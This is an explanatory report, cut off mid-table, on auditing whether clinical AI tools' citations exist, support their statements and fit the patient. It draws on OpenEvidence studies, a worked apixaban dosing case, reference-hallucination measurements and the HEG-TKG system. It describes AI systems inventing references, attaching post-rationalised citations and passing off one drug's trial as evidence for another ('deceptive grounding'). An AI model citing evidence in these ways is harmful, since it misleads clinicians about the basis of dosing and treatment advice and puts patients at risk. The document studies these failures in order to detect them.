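# Checking the reasoning of clinical AI systems that cite evidence

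## What it means to check a clinical system that cites evidence

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations for the care of a particular patient. Hospitals have used simple forms of it for decades, such as alerts when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. A newer form answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces its answer word by word. Because an LLM can produce fluent sentences that are false, many developers now attach citations to the output. For example, a sentence about a dose may link to a guideline, a trial or a drug label. Some developers also build systems from separate parts, each with an input, an output and a rule of operation that a person can read or re-run.

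Developers present citations as a reason to trust their systems. OpenEvidence (2026), which makes a question-answering service of the same name, said physicians trust its product because of the principle that every answer is "sourced, cited, and grounded in the peer-reviewed medical literature". A citation gives a reader somewhere to look, but how much the reader can learn there about whether a conclusion is justified depends on how the software produced the answer, who is checking, and what they check.

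### How a cited answer is made

Most clinical systems that cite evidence use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a collection of documents, and an LLM then writes an answer from the passages found.

A clinical system that cites evidence starts with a clinician's question. *OpenEvidence*, a product review from the University of Toronto (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), describes a tool that accepts both general clinical questions and the details of a patient's case. If the clinician leaves out a kidney result or a second drug, that fact is missing from every later step unless the software can read it from the health record.

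Next comes the search. Typically the developer has cut the documents into passages and converted each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The software converts the question in the same way and compares the two by cosine similarity. For a question vector *q* and a passage vector *p*,

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

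A value near 1 means that the question and the passage are about much the same thing. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* points out that this measures topical overlap. It doesn't reflect a study's quality, its date, or whether later research has contradicted it.

The software then selects the highest-ranking passages and discards the rest. A trial that ranks just below the cut-off cannot inform the answer through the search, and the reader gets no sign that it existed. Sensible Medicine gives the example of COURAGE, a trial that challenged the routine opening of blocked coronary arteries in patients with stable chest pain. For some years afterwards, a search would have returned more papers in favour of stents than against them, because more had been published.

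The LLM receives the question and the selected passages together and writes the answer. Both the passages and the patterns the model learned in training affect the wording, and a reader cannot tell from the finished text which of them a given sentence came from. Peng and Feng (2026) observe in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a conceptual paper on health information, that strong evidence, weak evidence and the model's own completions can all appear in one uninterrupted paragraph.

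Last, the software attaches the citations. In some designs the LLM produces the citation marker along with the sentence. In others a separate program searches for a passage that resembles the finished sentence, so the citation may point to a document the LLM did not use for the answer. Outsiders often cannot find out which design a tool uses. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared two specialised clinical tools with general-purpose LLMs and noted that the architectures, base models and training methods of such tools are not public.

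### How clinicians use these systems

The best figures on use come from a study of OpenEvidence that the medical journal JAMA published on 15 October 2026. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analysed about 271 million questions that 952,008 verified US clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, sent between January 2024 and June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that monthly active users grew from 355 to 703,265 over that period. Use has kept rising since, and Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports more than 42 million queries in September 2026.

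Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of physicians' queries concerned clinical decisions. In a sample of 38.8 million queries, which the researchers classified with the help of an LLM, 33.1% were about treatment and management and 13.9% about diagnosis. The treatment questions included how to adjust a dose, according to Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026). Physicians also often asked about topics outside their own specialty, and the share of such questions ranged from 35% among oncologists and haematologists to 88% among emergency physicians.

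Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the de-identified data but did not fund the study, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*. More importantly, the researchers did not measure whether the answers were accurate or what happened to the patients, so the figures are good evidence that clinicians rely on cited answers but don't show whether that reliance is justified.

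Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross wrote the editorial that JAMA printed alongside the study. According to Jeannot's *OpenEvidence* (2026), they warned that a citation does not validate an answer, because it does not guarantee that the software has interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. JAMA itself has a tie to OpenEvidence. AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* describes an agreement under which OpenEvidence's answers draw on the full text of the JAMA journals.

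### The clinician and the auditor

A clinician at the point of care has one patient and very little time. In an emergency department or urgent care clinic, physicians have "just minutes" to get through an enormous patient record, according to Joel Gordon, chief medical information officer of UW Health, quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations*. Emergency physicians also have the highest share of questions outside their specialty, so the clinicians with the least time to check an answer often have the least background for it. Jeannot argues that this raises the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

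Some clinicians check the evidence these systems cite. One emergency physician told NBC News about usually opening the cited papers, according to Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*. *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* makes physicians responsible for vetting the sources. But Peng and Feng distinguish between having a route to the evidence and having one that the intended reader can follow with reasonable effort. A link to a paywalled forty-page guideline meets only the first condition. Peng and Feng also hypothesize, but did not test, that when checking is laborious, seeing a citation may lead people to stop looking.

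The clinician knows a lot about the patient and can find out more by reading the chart, repeating a blood test, or asking what other tablets the patient takes.

An auditor, by contrast, reviews many cases, weeks or months later. The auditor may be a hospital safety committee, an outside researcher, or an official acting under a legal duty. With 500 answers about one drug, an auditor can see that the software drops the same condition every time, whereas a clinician with a single answer could only suspect a slip. But the auditor cannot question the patient and may not even have the answer. The audit therefore depends on provenance, meaning the recorded origin of each piece of information and the steps it went through: the question as the clinician typed it, the patient's data at that moment, the passages retrieved, the versions of the model and the document collection, and the text that appeared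 on the screen.

Repeating a query later cannot replace such records. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, notes as a limitation that the company updates the system continuously, which makes results from different dates hard to compare. An auditor who repeats a query months later is therefore testing a different version of the system from the one that gave the original answer.

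### Seven questions

Peng and Feng divide citation checking into whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the person's situation and intended action. For a clinical recommendation, it helps to divide the check more finely. The unit to check is the statement, a single checkable assertion, and an answer usually contains several. A full check has to settle seven things.

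1. Does the cited source exist?
2. Is it about the right drug, disease and population?
3. Does the source, read on its own, back the statement? This is citation support.
4. Is the statement as cautious as the source?
5. Did the answer leave out contrary evidence?
6. Does the conclusion fit this patient?
7. Did the source influence the output, or did the software merely attach it? This is citation faithfulness.

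A reader who compares the answer with the cited source can determine whether the source exists, is relevant and supports the answer, and whether the answer is as cautious as the source. The reader needs to run a new search to find evidence the system omitted. They need the patient's record to judge whether the evidence applies to the patient, and access to the system to judge whether the evidence influenced its answer.

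A checker can infer little about the other questions from a good result on one. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned to 150 standard prompts. The study confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. It did not assess whether the references supported the clinical claims, and other evaluators have found real references attached to statements that the sources do not support.

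### A worked example

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often treat it with apixaban (Eliquis), a drug that reduces clotting. Suppose a clinician asks a RAG system what dose of apixaban to give a patient with atrial fibrillation who is 82 years old, weighs 71 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL (creatinine is a blood marker that rises as kidney function falls). The system outputs two statements, both citing the US drug label. The first is that age 80 or over is a criterion for the reduced dose, and the second is that this patient should therefore take the reduced dose, 2.5 mg twice daily.

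The case is invented, but dosing errors in such tools are real. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports on a study that found errors in OpenEvidence, including a dangerously high drug dose and misread research.

The source is FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis, revised in April 2025, and a clinician can confirm in seconds that it exists.

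The cited passage is also about the right drug and the right disease, but checking this takes care. The same label gives 2.5 mg twice daily, with no condition on age, for preventing clots after hip or knee replacement and for patients who have had at least six months of treatment for a clot in the leg or lung. A search that returned either of those passages would have found the right drug at the same dose, but for the wrong disease. The indication is also limited to *nonvalvular* atrial fibrillation, and the label does not recommend the drug for people with prosthetic heart valves, so the clinician has to know whether this patient's atrial fibrillation is nonvalvular.

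On support, the two statements part ways. Age 80 or over is indeed on the list of criteria, so a checker who compares the first statement with the label will pass it. The second fails. For most patients with this condition the recommended dose is 5 mg twice daily, and the reduced dose applies only to patients who have at least two of three characteristics:

| Characteristic | Threshold on the label | This patient | Met? |
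|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 years or over | 82 years | Yes |
| Body weight | 60 kg or less | 71 kg | No |
| Serum creatinine | 1.5 mg/dL or more | 1.2 mg/dL | No |

The patient meets only one, so the dose on the label is 5 mg, and the software recommended half that. Everything the answer quotes from the label is true, but the software misapplied the criterion to the patient. Checking only the sentence about the criterion would miss this mistake.

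The answer is also less cautious than its source. The label makes the lower dose conditional, but the answer says "should" without stating the conditions. Had the software written that the patient might qualify for the lower dose, depending on weight and creatinine, the clinician would have known what to look up. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* describes a feature OpenEvidence added in July 2026 that grades each cited paper from A to D. Such a grade can help a clinician decide how much to rely on a study, but an answer can still omit the conditions stated in a source of the highest quality.

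In this case, the label itself contains the omitted contrary evidence. The 5 mg recommendation appears directly above the list of criteria. PrescriberPoint's *Apixaban Prescribing Information*, which reproduces the label, also shows that ARISTOTLE, the main trial in atrial fibrillation, used the same two-of-three rule. Patients like this one, if assigned to apixaban, were to take 5 mg, so the trial does not directly support giving them less. A clinician who opens the label will probably see the problem. But when the contrary evidence is in a different paper, no citation leads to it, and a clinician who opens every link will still not find it.

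The recommendation does not fit the patient, based on the three values given. But the clinician should also check the medication list, because another section of the label gives half the 5 mg dose for adults who take certain interacting drugs, such as ketoconazole, itraconazole and ritonavir. If this patient takes itraconazole, 2.5 mg twice daily is the right dose, but the software reached it for an invalid reason. An auditor who compared only the recommended dose with the correct dose would mark that answer as a success.

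Comparing the answer with the label cannot show whether the label influenced the recommendation. The LLM may have used the label but missed the requirement for two criteria. Or it may have learned a loose association between old age and lower doses from its training text, and would have written "2.5 mg" anyway, with the citation added afterwards (a post-rationalised citation). Both processes could produce the same answer. Someone with access to the system would have to run the question again with the label passage removed, or with the age threshold changed to 85, and see whether the recommendation changes. Clinicians won't do this between patients, but the difference matters to the developer, because a better passage from the label might correct the first fault and would do little for the second.

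## Whether the cited source exists and supports the statement

A clinician who doubts one answer can open the source and read it, as in the apixaban example. To learn how often citations fail, an evaluator has to do the same for hundreds or thousands of answers under a fixed rule that records existence and support separately. In *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, two reviewers found every combination. Some citations led to a real source that contained the information, and others to a real source that did not. Some links opened a different page from the one named, but the information was there. In other cases, both the source and the information were made up.

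### Invented references and misplaced identifiers

An LLM that answers from memory can produce a reference whose authors, journal and year fit the topic even though the paper does not exist. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, measured how often this happened in March 2026 with search switched off. They asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 each for ten recent references on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain injury and stroke, and told the models not to invent any. Two specialists looked up all 300 references without knowing which model had produced each one. Of these, 165 (55.0%) contained some error, including 85 (28.3% of the total) that did not exist. The share of invented references was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4.

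Systems that search first invent sources much less often, and Lotan and colleagues confirmed no case of it in OpenEvidence's answers. General-purpose models with web search do less well. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that, across ten systems, 3.0% to 13.3% of the web addresses cited were invented. Rao and colleagues requested each cited page and, when one did not load, looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead address as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it did not. They describe these rates as lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never captured would also count as invented, so the true rates could be lower.

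They then gave three newer models with search expert-written questions from 32 fields. In health care and medicine, 17.4% of the web addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not load, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include both invented addresses and pages that their owners had taken down. Across all fields, GPT-5.1 gave about four times as many addresses per question as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but twice the proportion did not load, so a long list of citations was not a sign of reliability.

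Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers, confirmed dead links fell below 1% for each model. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

A working link is weaker evidence when the identifier is a number. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, gives every paper a number of up to eight digits, and most of those numbers are taken, so an invented one will probably link to a real paper. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*. They wrote 36 cases about three pairs of nerve and muscle diseases that doctors easily confuse, such as myasthenia gravis and Lambert-Eaton syndrome, and asked LLMs for diagnoses, disease timelines and treatment advice without giving them any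 retrieved evidence.

Left to their default behaviour, four models produced two PubMed identifiers between them, both for papers in unrelated fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gave 89 references in the form "Wolfe et al., 2016", none of which Ahmed and colleagues could match to a specific publication. They then instructed three models to cite a PubMed identifier for every claim:

| Model | Identifiers cited | Paper in the right field | Real paper in another field | No such paper |
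|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 88 (15.3%) | 455 (78.9%) | 34 (5.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 49 (11.8%) | 331 (79.8%) | 35 (8.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 163 | 17 (10.4%) | 135 (82.8%) | 11 (6.7%) |

About 94% of the identifiers from Claude Opus 4.6 belong to real papers, so a program that tested only for existence would pass nearly all of them. A PubMed number written from memory usually opens a real paper about something else, and a hurried reader may not notice the mismatch. Web addresses written from memory are easier to catch because they tend to fail when clicked.

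The 15.3% figure is a rough measure of whether the cited papers were on the right topic. Ahmed and colleagues counted a paper as relevant if a program found one of about 30 disease terms in its title. This method would assign a useful paper to another field if its title lacked those terms, and would count a paper on the right disease as relevant even if it had no bearing on the statement. The share of citations that supported their statements is therefore unknown, and probably lower than 15.3%. The result also concerns models citing from memory, which most clinical products do not do.

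### From statements to a support rate

To measure support, an evaluator splits the answer into statements, pairs each statement with the sources cited for it, and usually classifies each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. A source entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the source is true, contradicts it if the statement must then be false, and is neutral otherwise. The drug label for Eliquis (apixaban) entails the statement that age 80 or over is a criterion for the lower dose. It contradicts the statement that an 82-year-old who meets no other criterion should take that dose. It is neutral on the statement that cardiologists prefer apixaban for patients over 80.

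Evaluators summarise the labels as the share of statements that are supported and the share of answers in which every statement is supported. Suppose ten answers contain five statements each, and five of the 50 statements lack support. The share of statements supported is 90% however those five are distributed. The share of answers fully supported is 90% if all five are in one answer, but 50% if one is in each of five answers.

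*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, the best-known measurement of this kind in medicine. The automated pipeline generates medical questions, collects an LLM's answers and their sources, splits each answer into statements, and has another LLM, called an LLM judge, decide whether the sources support each statement. Wu and colleagues ran seven models on 800 questions, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. For most models, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

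These figures depend on the accuracy of the LLM judge. In the study's preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the judge agreed with a panel of doctors on 88% of the pairs they checked. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, the researchers' own account, adds that the judge agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. That makes it about as good as a single doctor for this task. But if its mistakes on the other 12% were mostly in one direction, the true share of unsupported statements could be well above or below 30%.

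### Unsupported statements cluster

The two figures for GPT-4o with web search also carry information about where the errors fall. If each statement had a 70% chance of support, independently of the others, an answer with *n* statements would be fully supported with probability

P(fully supported) = 0.7ⁿ

If errors were independent, the share of fully supported answers would be 49% for answers with two statements, 17% for five and 3% for ten. The observed share was a little over half, which independent errors could produce only if a typical answer had fewer than two statements. SourceCheckup's data contain an average of about ten statement-source pairs per answer (58,000 / (7 × 800)). A statement with several sources counts as several pairs, so the average number of statements is below ten, but it is unlikely to be as low as two.

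Variation in answer length doesn't fully explain the gap. Mixing short and long answers raises the predicted share of fully supported answers, because very short ones often pass. But if half the answers had one statement and half had nine, independent errors would still leave only 37% fully supported. It is more plausible that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. The search may be one cause, since returning poor pages for a question weakens the support for every statement in the answer. The published rates cannot confirm that explanation.

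Clustering helps a clinician who has time for only a few checks. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that an ordinary LLM answer to one of their cases contains 28 claims and would take about 70 minutes to verify by hand, so nobody will verify it all. Suppose, to match the figures above, that half of all answers are clean and that 60% of the statements in the other half lack support. If a clinician picks one statement at random and finds it supported, the probability that the whole answer is clean rises from 50% to 71%. Three supported statements in a row raise it to 94%. If errors were independent, three good results would provide no information about the remaining statements. When errors cluster, one unsupported statement is also a strong reason to distrust the rest of that answer.

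### What newer models have added

SourceCheckup's 30% is for GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced, and may not be the rate for current systems. Rao and colleagues studied later models with search but tested only whether the cited pages exist, and Seifi and Seyfi switched search off.

In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, Dhaimade and Henderson (2026) asked GPT-5.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 to cite sources for their answers to a 331-question examination for trainees in gum disease. A specialist counted a citation as completely valid only if the source existed and accurately supported the information. Both models answered most questions correctly (GPT-5.0 got 84% right when it received them one at a time), but invalid citations were frequent, and most of those were critically wrong, meaning fabricated, inaccessible or unrelated. Citation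 validity was also unrelated to whether the answer was correct, so a clinician cannot use either one to judge the other. Only one person judged the citations. The models ran in ordinary chat windows at default settings, which makes it hard to separate the effect of search from that of memory.

No one appears to have published figures on how often cited sources support the individual statements made by 2026 models that search before answering medical questions. The rate may well have improved since GPT-4o, but the size of any improvement is unknown.

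### HEG-TKG and its 99%

Ahmed and colleagues also built a system, HEG-TKG, to solve the problem they had measured. It is organised around a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between named things. For example, a link might connect Duchenne muscular dystrophy to corticosteroids through the relation "treated with". Each link includes the identifier of the paper it came from.

The graphs start with a small set of links that a researcher extracted from curated references such as GeneReviews, a collection of expert summaries of genetic diseases. Two LLMs then extract more links from about 2,000 PubMed abstracts, with a supporting quotation for each link. Software merges duplicates and grades every link. A link is GOLD if it comes from a curated source or matches one that does, SILVER if two models extracted it or it appears in two papers, and BRONZE if only one model extracted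 it, from a single paper. The three graphs, one for each pair of diseases, contain 6,316 links from 987 papers.

For each question, the software retrieves the relevant links (181 on average) and passes them with their identifiers to GPT-4.1, which is prompted to keep the identifiers in its answer. The model therefore copies identifiers from its input instead of recalling them. All 203 identifiers in its answers existed and passed the keyword test for the right field. For ensuring that cited sources exist, this is a real advance on citing from memory.

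Ahmed and colleagues also conclude that traceability requires graph structure. Their evidence is that a comparison system, which received many of the same documents as plain passages, produced no verifiable citations. But they had not attached PubMed identifiers to those passages, their prompt suggested attributions such as "per GeneReviews", and their score counted only PubMed identifiers, so the comparison system could hardly have scored above zero. A fair test would have attached the same identifiers to the passages, because the benefit may come entirely from supplying identifiers and not from the graph.

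For support, the paper's abstract reports "99% claim-support agreement" on 200 claims. Ahmed and colleagues drew the sample from 858 pairs of claims and cited papers, balanced it across the diseases and grades, and allowed no more than five claims per paper. GPT-4.1 then read each claim beside the abstract of the cited paper and chose a label:

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed by the abstract | 106 | 53% |
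| Neutral | 92 | 46% |
| Contradicted by the abstract | 2 | 1% |

The 99% is the sum of the first two rows, so it means "not contradicted". That is a very weak standard, because a paper on an unrelated subject rarely contradicts anything about myasthenia gravis. Most of the misplaced identifiers that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from memory would probably pass too. Ahmed and colleagues compare their 1% with published rates of 18% to 50% for fabricated citations and unsupported claims in medical text from LLMs. The 47% that the abstract did not entail is a closer match to unsupported claims.

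Both contradictions were real errors. In one, the answer gave the correct time course for Guillain-Barré syndrome but cited a review of a different nerve disease. In the other, the answer gave the frequency of an antibody as about 6%, but the cited abstract gave 4.2%.

#### Checking against abstracts

Some of the 92 neutral claims may have support in the full text of the cited paper, which GPT-4.1 did not read. Ahmed and colleagues offer this to explain why GOLD claims, which should inspire the most confidence, did worst. The cited abstracts entailed none of the seven GOLD claims, compared with 36% of the SILVER claims and 67% of the BRONZE claims. The explanation is convincing for five of the GOLD claims, because they all cite one treatment guideline whose abstract describes how the guideline is organised and gives few clinical details.

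It works less well for the other 193. The software had built nearly the whole graph from abstracts and required a quotation from the abstract for every link it extracted, so the abstract should entail any claim that faithfully restated a link. Almost half of the SILVER and BRONZE claims failed this test, which suggests that support was lost between the abstract and the finished sentence. GPT-4.1 may have widened a claim, combined several facts under one tag or put a tag on the wrong sentence. It may also have judged the claims too strictly. The audit cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and doing so would require the full papers.

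Some citations labelled neutral are wrong. One of the neurologists who rated the answers had independently flagged two cited papers as poor matches. An answer cited one of them, a paper on myasthenia gravis of the eye, with a GOLD tag for the prognosis of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The two papers appeared seven times in the sample, and GPT-4.1 labelled all seven citations neutral. Ahmed and colleagues rightly treat this as agreement between the neurologist and the judge, but it also means that the 99% figure counts seven known mismatches as successes.

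The results are also less certain because GPT-4.1 graded answers it had written itself. No doctor labelled the 200 claims for comparison, although doctors had labelled a sample of SourceCheckup's pairs. The paper's confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes, and an LLM judge that is wrong on even a few percent of pairs cannot establish a contradiction rate of 1%.

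#### Statements without a tag

Only 37% of the claims in HEG-TKG's answers carry a PubMed identifier (PMID). Ahmed and colleagues still put the system's verifiability at 100%, reasoning that each output is "generated entirely from a PMID-backed evidence context" and that the software stores the full list of retrieved links.

Their prompts contradict this. For all three kinds of question, they instructed GPT-4.1 that it could, and should, add its own clinical expertise and cover important points missing from the graph. They also acknowledge in the supplement that the model can supply features from its training when the graph lacks them. An untagged sentence may therefore have no source in the stored list.

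In one experiment, Ahmed and colleagues inserted 15 false statements into the evidence. In 12 cases GPT-4.1 gave the correct information anyway, so it must have drawn on something other than the false statement, most likely its training. In one case it mixed the false and correct versions. In the remaining two it repeated the false statement, including a claim that corticosteroids are contraindicated in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, where they are standard treatment. Ahmed and colleagues count all 15 errors as detectable by following the citation, but a clinician would have to be suspicious enough to follow it.

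Even when an untagged sentence comes from the graph, the stored list shows only what the model received, so someone would have to search about 181 links for the one that matches. An auditor with time could do this, but a clinician in a consultation could not. If 37% of claims have a tag and the abstract entails 53% of tagged claims, a reader can go directly from a tag to a supporting abstract for roughly one claim in five. This estimate leaves out claims tagged only with the name of a curated source and those whose support is in the full text.

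Ahmed and colleagues summarise performance in a single score, the Provenance Gap:

gap = max(coverage − tagged share × reliability, 0)

Coverage is the fraction of expected clinical points that appear in the answer. The tagged share is the fraction of claims with an identifier, and reliability is a constant the researchers chose (0.97 for HEG-TKG). A lower gap is better. HEG-TKG's average gap was 0.37, against 0.74 for GPT-4.1 without the graph. But leaving out expected points also lowers the gap. For one Duchenne case, HEG-TKG covered 38% of the expected points, tagged 45% of its claims and had a gap of zero, the best possible. For a myasthenia case, it covered every expected point, tagged 22% of its claims and had a gap of 0.78, slightly worse than GPT-4.1's average without the graph.

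#### Judges that cannot see the source

Three older, cheaper LLMs also rated how verifiable the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without any information from PubMed, they gave HEG-TKG 4.59 and plain GPT-4.1 4.34. The difference was not statistically significant, and the LLMs agreed with one another slightly less than chance would predict. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge without access to the sources rates how well referenced a text looks.

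The plain GPT-4.1 answers contained almost no identifiers, and the scoring instructions reserved the lowest mark for answers without citations. One judge still gave all of these answers full marks, though the lack of identifiers was visible in the text alone. Weak judges therefore explain part of the failure, and stronger ones might do better.

In a second round, each judge received a report of which identifiers existed and were relevant. The score for plain GPT-4.1 fell to 1.38, HEG-TKG's stayed at 4.65, and agreement became excellent. But the new prompt also told the judges to give a low score if the report showed no identifiers and a high one if most were relevant, so the round shows only that the judges can follow an instruction. SourceCheckup provides better evidence that LLM judges can be useful, because its judge read the cited source itself and the judge's labels could be compared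 with those of doctors.

Three neurologists who co-authored the paper also rated verifiability, and each scored HEG-TKG higher, by between 0.67 and 1.65 points. They did not know which system had produced an answer, but only one set of answers had visible tags. Their ratings show that doctors notice and value the tags, but do not measure whether the tags are correct.

### How often human authors misquote

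Unsupported citations are much older than LLMs. In research on medical journals, a quotation error is a claim that the cited source does not support. Researchers usually call an error major if the source gives no support at all. One early study found that authors had claimed immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited papers that never mention the condition. A minor error is a slip such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

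*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained errors, with major errors in 11.9%. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated a total error rate of 16.9%, with major errors in 8.0%.

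The error rate fell because the counting method changed, not because authors became more careful. Papers often cite the same reference several times, and many of the older studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, which inflates the rate. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* had already recalculated the rate per quotation and obtained 14.5%. When Baethge and Jergas applied their new method to the 28 studies from 2015, the rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%, and they found no trend over time. Individual studies vary widely, and a new study would be expected to find a rate between 5% and 46%.

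The closest human equivalent of an unsupported statement is a major error, and the rates are 8% for journal authors and about 30% for GPT-4o with web search. These can only be compared roughly, because the human figure comes mostly from reviewers reading peer-reviewed articles, while the GPT-4o figure comes from an LLM judge reading web sources cited in answers to generated questions. Still, the gap is wide enough that ordinary scholarly carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it. HEG-TKG's 47% is not comparable because GPT-4.1 saw only abstracts.

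Human errors can also end up in the software's answers. A RAG system retrieves from the same literature, including reviews that describe other people's trials. If a review misquotes a trial and the LLM repeats the review accurately, the cited source supports the statement, and the statement will pass every check described here. Someone has to read the trial that the review cites to find the mistake.

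## How a real, relevant source can still mislead

An answer can cite a real source on the right topic and still mislead a clinician. The evidence may be about a different drug, the answer may claim more than the source does, the patients in the study may differ from the clinician's patient, or the software may have left out a study with the opposite result.

### Evidence about a different drug or disease

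Suppose a clinician asks an AI system how well edoxaban, an anti-clotting drug, prevents stroke in atrial fibrillation. The system answers that patients taking edoxaban had fewer strokes than those taking warfarin, an older anti-clotting drug, and cites ARISTOTLE. ARISTOTLE is a real trial of stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation, and it did find fewer strokes than with warfarin, but it tested apixaban, not edoxaban.

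*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026), a paper from the South Korean medical AI company Lunit, gave this error its name. It defines deceptive grounding as presenting evidence about one drug as evidence about the drug in the question. Every claim in such an answer comes from a real document, so checks for invented facts and citations don't detect the error.

A strict check of support should catch the error, since a trial of apixaban does not entail a statement about edoxaban. But answers often leave out the drug's name. "Patients had fewer strokes than those taking warfarin" agrees with the results of ARISTOTLE, and an evaluator can tell that the evidence is about the wrong drug only by reading the question. An evaluator who splits an answer into statements and checks each one alone can easily miss the mismatch.

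Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a benchmark that varied several conditions in combination. Under the conditions that produced the most errors, the rate of deceptive grounding ranged from 8% to 87% across models. Models with extra training on medical text reached 86.7%. The researchers conclude that such training makes the problem worse, and the result shows at least that it does not prevent it.

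They also looked for the cause by removing the drug-specific clinical results from the retrieved documents. The models stopped attributing evidence to the wrong drug, but they didn't start answering correctly. In all the remaining failures, they made something up. A model without evidence on the drug in question seems to use another drug's results if the documents contain any, and to invent something if they don't.

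Because the benchmark was designed to provoke errors, its rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Caruzzo and colleagues used 740 drug-disease pairs to test a RAG system already in service. The overall rate was 7.8%, or about 58 pairs, and it rose to 13.6% for recently approved drugs. A likely reason is that a new drug has few papers, so the search fills the rest of its results with papers about older drugs of the same type. Clinicians may also be most likely to look up a drug when it is new. These figures come from one system, and others could do better or worse.

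The proposed remedy is an entity check, which compares the drug and disease in the cited evidence with those in the question. Against human labels, the check had a precision of 97.0% (the share of its warnings that were right) and a recall of 98.7% (the share of real errors it found). But precision depends on how common the error is. If a check reached these figures on a set where half the answers were wrong, its precision would fall to about 73% on a set where 7.8% were wrong, and roughly one warning in four would be false. Those false warnings would still be worth accepting because the error is so hard to see.

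The same thing happens with diseases. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), clinical reviewers marked down answers that cited studies of ulcerative colitis for a question about Crohn's disease. Both are inflammatory bowel diseases treated with some of the same drugs, so the citation looks reasonable at a glance. The reviewers noted that OpenEvidence rarely misread the questions. They assessed 2024 systems, so their result is a better guide to the kind of error to look for than to its current rate.

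LLMs are good at spotting a wrong drug when their task is to audit a recommendation. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests this on recommendations of the kind made by molecular tumour boards, meetings at which specialists match drugs to the gene changes in a patient's cancer. Each faulty case has an expected label, such as "unsupported" or "partially supported". Results for five of the systems were:

| Fault in the case | Share given the expected label |
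|---|---|
| Wrong drug | 92–100% |
| Wrong clinical context | 97–100% |
| Invented gene variant | 92–100% |
| Critical information missing | 0–37% |
| Unsafe overconfidence | 0–17% |

Some of the wrong labels may have been too harsh rather than too lenient, so the low figures do not mean that the systems approved all the other cases. Still, the systems recognised a wrong name far more reliably than they judged how strong a claim the evidence could support.

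### Claims stronger than their source

Valproate is an epilepsy drug that can harm an unborn child. One source describes its use in pregnancy as "associated with" a risk of neurodevelopmental disorders of up to 40%. An answer that cites that source for the claim that valproate "results in" this risk is making a causal claim when the source reports an association.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, use the term citation laundering for cases in which a related source makes an overly strong claim look justified. They describe the force of a claim along five dimensions. A claim is calibrated if it does not exceed the cited passage on any of them. Their examples come from general sources as well as medical ones:

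| Dimension | What the source supports | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Valproate is associated with a risk | Valproate results in that risk |
| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to a 14th-century plague | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | A trial result in children | The same result in patients generally |
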